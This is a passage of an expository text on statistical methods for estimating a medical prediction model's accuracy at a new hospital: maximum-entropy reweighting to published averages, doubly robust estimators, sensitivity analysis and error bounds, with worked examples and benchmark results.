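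Σ wᵢzᵢ = μ, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0.

With thousands of patients and a few dozen statistics, there are usually infinitely many solutions. El-Hay and Yanover choose the one closest to equal weights, which in their main version is the one with the highest entropy:

maximise −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ.

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero once we add a multiplier for each condition, which gives

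−log wᵢ − 1 + ν · zᵢ + λ = 0, so wᵢ ∝ exp(ν · zᵢ).

This is the log-linear form that Mandoline and raking also use. The analyst fits only one coefficient in ν for each published statistic, however many patients there are, then calculates the model's accuracy, AUROC or another measure on the weighted patients.

Preferring even weights also means assuming that, of all the populations with the published averages, the real target is similar to the one that differs least from the source. El-Hay and Yanover call this assumption proximity.

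### A worked example with two averages

Suppose the source hospital has 1,000 labelled patients, of whom 30% are over 65 and 20% have diabetes. The new hospital reports 60% and 40%, respectively. The table shows the most even weights on the source patients that match the new hospital's percentages, scaled to average 1.

| | Neither | Diabetes only | Over 65 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
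| Model's accuracy | 95% | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weighted share | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Being over 65 triples a patient's weight, and having diabetes doubles it. The model's accuracy is 90% on the source data and an estimated 84% at the new hospital. The effective sample size is 625.

Other weights match the two averages equally well. If a share s of the new hospital's patients are over 65 and have diabetes, then 60% − s are only over 65, 40% − s only have diabetes, and s have neither. The target accuracy is then

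87% − 10% · s,

provided that accuracy within each group has not changed. Since s can be anything from 0 to 40%, the true accuracy could lie anywhere between 83% and 87%. The most even weights put s at 30%, because they preserve the association between age and diabetes found in the source. In both the source and the weighted data, the odds of having diabetes are three times as high for patients over 65 as for younger ones. If the new hospital also published the share of patients with both characteristics, the analyst would not need this assumption.

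### Averages for patients with and without the outcome

Many studies report separate averages for patients with and without the outcome, such as a complication. El-Hay and Yanover's method can also match these averages and the overall outcome rate. In this case the target site has labels but shares only summaries of them, so the analyst knows more than in the earlier sections.

This can resolve the ambiguity at the clinic described earlier, where 78% of the patients had a cough after either a new referral rule or an epidemic. Suppose the clinic publishes its infection rate and the percentages of infected and uninfected patients who cough. After the referral rule, 61% of patients are infected, and 96% of infected patients and 50% of uninfected patients cough. During the epidemic, 80% are infected, and 90% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected patients cough. Either set of figures determines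 the share of patients in each of the four combinations of cough and infection, and so the model's accuracy.

With many features, the averages in each outcome group don't determine how the features combine. The estimate then depends on the proximity assumption again.

### When no weights fit

Sometimes no weights reproduce the published averages. In the simplest case, some target patients have a condition that no source patient has. The problem can also arise when every condition appears in the source. Suppose that no source patient under 40 has diabetes, but the new hospital reports that 80% of its patients are under 40 and 30% have diabetes. At least 10% of its patients must then be both under 40 and diabetic, and the source has no such patients to reweight.

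For these cases, El-Hay and Yanover relax the problem to

minimise ‖ Σ wᵢzᵢ − μ ‖ + λ · D(w),

where D(w) measures how far the weights are from equal. They set λ to 0.000001, so matching the averages matters far more than keeping the weights even. This always gives an answer, but the weighted patients may still differ from the target, so the analyst has to check how close the match is.

The later benchmark in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) uses such a check. It also requires every weighted average to be within 0.1 standard deviations of the target's average. For a condition that affects 20% of patients, this allows a difference of about 4 percentage points.

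A weighted source sample can match the target's summary statistics perfectly without covering the target population. Suppose all the source patients are 50 years old, while half the target patients are 20 and half are 80. Equal weights reproduce the target's average age, but the source has no patients of either age. Publishing the variance of age, or the share of patients in each of several age groups, would reveal the problem.

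### Tests on simulated and British patients

El-Hay and Yanover first tested the method on simulated data with ten features, two of which affected the outcome directly. These effects were weaker in the target, so the data included a concept shift. They also varied how much the correlations between features changed. The method received the mean and variance of each feature in each outcome group, but no correlations. The table gives averages over 200 simulated models with datasets of 5,000.

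| Change in correlations | Source AUROC | Target AUROC | Average estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 |

Using the source AUROC unchanged would have given an error of over 0.11 in every row. The method removed about 90% of this error when the correlations changed little, but only about 60% when they changed a lot. The weights also became less even, with their average KL divergence from equal weights rising from 0.41 to 4.04. At 4.04, the effective sample size is at most 5,000 · exp(−4.04) ≈ 88.

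The researchers then used British primary care records to predict intestinal surgery or death within three years of a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. In one test, they treated English patients aged 64 or younger as the source and older ones as the target, and left age out of the features. The rate of surgery or death was 8% in the source and 31% in the target. They also tried to predict performance for younger patients from older ones, and for Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland from England. The estimated AUROC was generally close to the actual one. These tests were fairly favourable because all the patients came from the same database, with the same coding of diagnoses.

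A harder test used the British records to estimate how well three stroke risk scores would work for women with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in databases elsewhere. El-Hay and Yanover took the target averages from the study by Reps and colleagues, which had also measured the scores' actual performance. For the ATRIA score, the estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUROC than the British AUROC was, and in the last it was not.

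Some of the error may have come from the labels. Primary care records often miss strokes in patients who die, so the researchers counted deaths as strokes in the British data. The source and target outcomes therefore differed somewhat, and matching patient characteristics can't correct for that.

### A benchmark on five American databases

The 2023 benchmark used real differences between large databases. The models predicted whether patients taking medication for major depression would have a first fracture, seizure, gastrointestinal bleed, or episode of diarrhea or insomnia within a year of the diagnosis.

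| Database | Patients | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance through employers | 2,365,324 | 0.7% |
| Medicaid, for people with low incomes | 660,158 | 3.0% |
| Supplementary Medicare insurance, for retirees | 205,789 | 97.2% |
| Optum health records | 3,309,284 | 20.6% |
| Optum insurance claims | 1,678,579 | 30.3% |

For each database and outcome, El-Hay and colleagues trained two models, one on age and sex alone and one that also used 84 items of medical history. They then estimated each model's performance on the other four databases, which makes 200 possible estimates. To calculate the weights, they matched only the features the model used.

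They measured AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. They plotted the errors but gave no table of averages. For most of the larger models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the true value than the source AUROC was, but for the models with only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away.

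In some of those cases, the checks had rejected the larger model for the same pair of databases. Its 84 additional features showed differences between the patients that age and sex did not. For example, the employer database needs weights of about 139 for its patients over 65 to match the retirees. Those patients may well differ in health from retirees of the same age, and averages of age and sex do not show this difference.

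El-Hay and colleagues found it intriguing that the Brier estimates were very accurate for both kinds of model. One likely reason is that the Brier score of a rare outcome depends mostly on how common the outcome is. Gastrointestinal bleeds occurred in 0.35% of the employer database's patients and 1.6% of the retirees. A model that gave everyone a risk of 0.35% would have a Brier score of about 0.003 for the employer database and 0.016 for the retirees. Weights that match the outcome rate would predict this difference correctly, even if they didn't help estimate how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. AUROC measures that separation, so the AUROC results are a better test of the method.

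El-Hay and colleagues conclude that external validation will probably be unavoidable eventually. They recommend using the estimates to compare candidate models and rule out poor ones early. External validation can also take less than the usual three years. Reps and colleagues showed that hospitals whose records share a common format can run the same test at several sites within days, without pooling their data.

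### Modelling the accuracy as well as the weights

If the new hospital can share individual patient characteristics but not outcomes, the analyst can also estimate the model's performance there with either of two methods from *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021). Both assume covariate shift and a source that covers the target. The analyst can include characteristics that the prediction model doesn't use, since these may be needed to make patients at the two hospitals comparable.

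The first way is the familiar weighted average. The second is to fit a function m(x) on the source data that predicts whether the model is right on input x, then average m over the target patients:

(1/U) Σ m(xⱼ),

where U is the number of target patients. With one value of m for each cell, this is the same as reweighting by cells.

In a simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, the mean squared error in predicting a numerical outcome was 45.8 in the target. The estimate from the unweighted source data was only 22.5, while the weighted estimates averaged 45.8 over 10,000 runs. The weights came from a classifier of the correct form, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the weights are wrong.

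A third method protects against such mistakes by combining the two:

(1/U) Σ m(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) · (cᵢ − m(xᵢ)),

where i runs over the n source patients, ŵ is the estimated weight, and c again marks a correct answer. It starts with the predicted accuracy and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the source patients. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, credit this estimator to Morrison and colleagues (2022). Statisticians call it doubly robust, because it approaches the right answer in large samples if either ŵ or m is correct.

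To see why, let w be the true weight and a(x) the model's true accuracy on input x. With unlimited data, the combined estimate is Eₜ(m) + Eₛ(ŵ · (a − m)), and the true target accuracy is Eₜ(a). By the importance-weighting identity, Eₜ(m − a) = Eₛ(w · (m − a)), so

estimate − true accuracy = Eₛ( (ŵ − w) · (a − m) ).

This is zero if ŵ = w, whatever m is, and also if m = a, whatever ŵ is.

Suppose patients over 65 make up 30% of the source and 60% of the target. If the model is right on 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, its target accuracy is 78%.

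| What the analyst gets wrong | Weighting | Modelling the accuracy | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| m is 84% for everyone | 78% | 84% | 78% |
| All weights are 1 | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Both are partly wrong | 81% | 80.2% | 79.1% |

In the last row, the weights make older patients 45% of the weighted source instead of 60%, and m is 88% for younger patients and 75% for older ones. The combination does best because its error comes from multiplying the two mistakes. But it can do worse than modelling alone, because in a group whose estimated weight is more than twice the true one, the correction turns an error in m into a larger error in the opposite direction.

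Having the errors multiply also helps when the analyst uses flexible machine learning methods, which often need a lot of data. If the errors in ŵ and m each shrink as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for the error of a simple average.

### Which methods need the patients' records

Training a classifier to find the weights requires individual records from both hospitals. Averaging m over the target patients also requires their records, but the analyst doesn't have to see them. The target hospital could apply m to its own patients and report only the average.

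If m is a linear function of the published statistics, even this is unnecessary, since its target average follows from μ. In that case, El-Hay and Yanover's weights have the same protection as the combined method. Because they match the published averages, they also match the average of m, so that Σ wᵢm(xᵢ) = Eₜ(m). The combined estimate then becomes

Eₜ(m) + Σ wᵢ · (cᵢ − m(xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢcᵢ,

which is the ordinary weighted estimate. Under covariate shift, it is therefore right in large samples if either the true weights are log-linear or the accuracy is linear in the published statistics.

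In the two-average example, the estimate of 84% is right if age and diabetes are associated as strongly at the new hospital as in the source. Otherwise, the weights give the right answer only if the effects of the two characteristics on accuracy are additive, as in the example of comments about women and religion.

### How much a change in outcomes would matter

All these estimates can be wrong if similar patients have different outcomes at the new hospital, for example because it treats them differently. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much the estimate would change under a stated difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, Steingrimsson and colleagues' 2023 method assumes that

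odds of the outcome in the target = e^η × odds in the source

for every patient with the same characteristics. With η = 0, nothing has changed, and with η = 0.69 the odds double. The data can't determine η, so the analyst tries a range of values.

Suppose a model predicts a complication for every high-risk patient and none for low-risk patients. At the source hospital, 70% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have a complication. At the target hospital, 60% of patients are low-risk.

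| | Odds halved | Odds unchanged | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on low-risk patients | 94.7% | 90% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy on high-risk patients | 53.8% | 70% | 82.4% |
| Target accuracy | 78.4% | 82% | 82.0% |
| Complication rate in the target | 24.7% | 34% | 43.9% |

Doubling the odds hardly changes the overall accuracy, because the gain in accuracy among high-risk patients offsets the loss among the others. An analyst can use the last row to choose a plausible range for η. If the new hospital expects 25% to 44% of its patients to have complications, the odds have changed by a factor of about one half to two.

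The method multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which may be unrealistic. If the odds doubled only for low-risk patients, the target accuracy would be 77.1%, below every value in the table. The complication rate would be 38.9%, and an analyst who used this rate to choose η would estimate an accuracy of about 82.5%.

Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to a 1970s study of heart surgery. The source was 430 patients who had declined to join a randomised trial and had surgery. The researchers used about half of them to fit a model that predicts death within ten years, and the rest to evaluate it. The target was 337 trial participants who had surgery. In the source, 18.6% had died. The researchers considered target death rates from half to twice this figure, which correspond to η between −0.95 and 1.25.

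The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Much of this range reflects the death rate. Giving every patient the correct average risk would produce a score of 0.08 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest. A reliable figure for the target's death rate would therefore narrow the range considerably, even without individual outcomes.

### The simplest bound

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a particular pattern of change can limit its size instead. Suppose accuracy within each cell changes by at most d between the source and the target. By the within-cell error identity from the blurry photographs,

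| true accuracy − estimate | = | Σ Tₖ · (Aₖᵗ − Aₖˢ) | ≤ Σ Tₖ · d = d,

where Tₖ is cell k's share of the target and Aₖᵗ and Aₖˢ are the target and source accuracies. The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore off by at most d. It is off by exactly d if accuracy rises by d in every cell or falls by d in every cell. If some cells are more stable than others, each can have its own limit dₖ, and the bound becomes Σ Tₖdₖ.

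The bound assumes that the analyst knows what share of the target patients is in each cell. With only two published averages, as in the example of age and diabetes, the accuracy could lie between 83% and 87%. If accuracy within each cell can also change by up to 2 points, the range becomes 81% to 89%. With 1,000 source patients, sampling error adds a margin of about 3 points at 95% confidence.

Patients with no counterpart in the source widen the range further, because the model's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%. If they make up 5% of the target and the model's estimated accuracy on the others is 84%, the overall accuracy lies between 79.8% and 84.8%, even with d = 0.

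The new hospital's data can't determine d, but labelled data from several other hospitals can suggest a reasonable value. If accuracy on older patients with diabetes varies by 6 points between those hospitals, a limit of 2 points for the next one would be hard to justify. The analyst can also calculate how large d would have to be to change the decision. If the new hospital requires 80% accuracy and knows its cell shares well enough to trust the 84% estimate, the model qualifies as long as accuracy within the cells falls by no more than 4 points, before allowing for sampling error.
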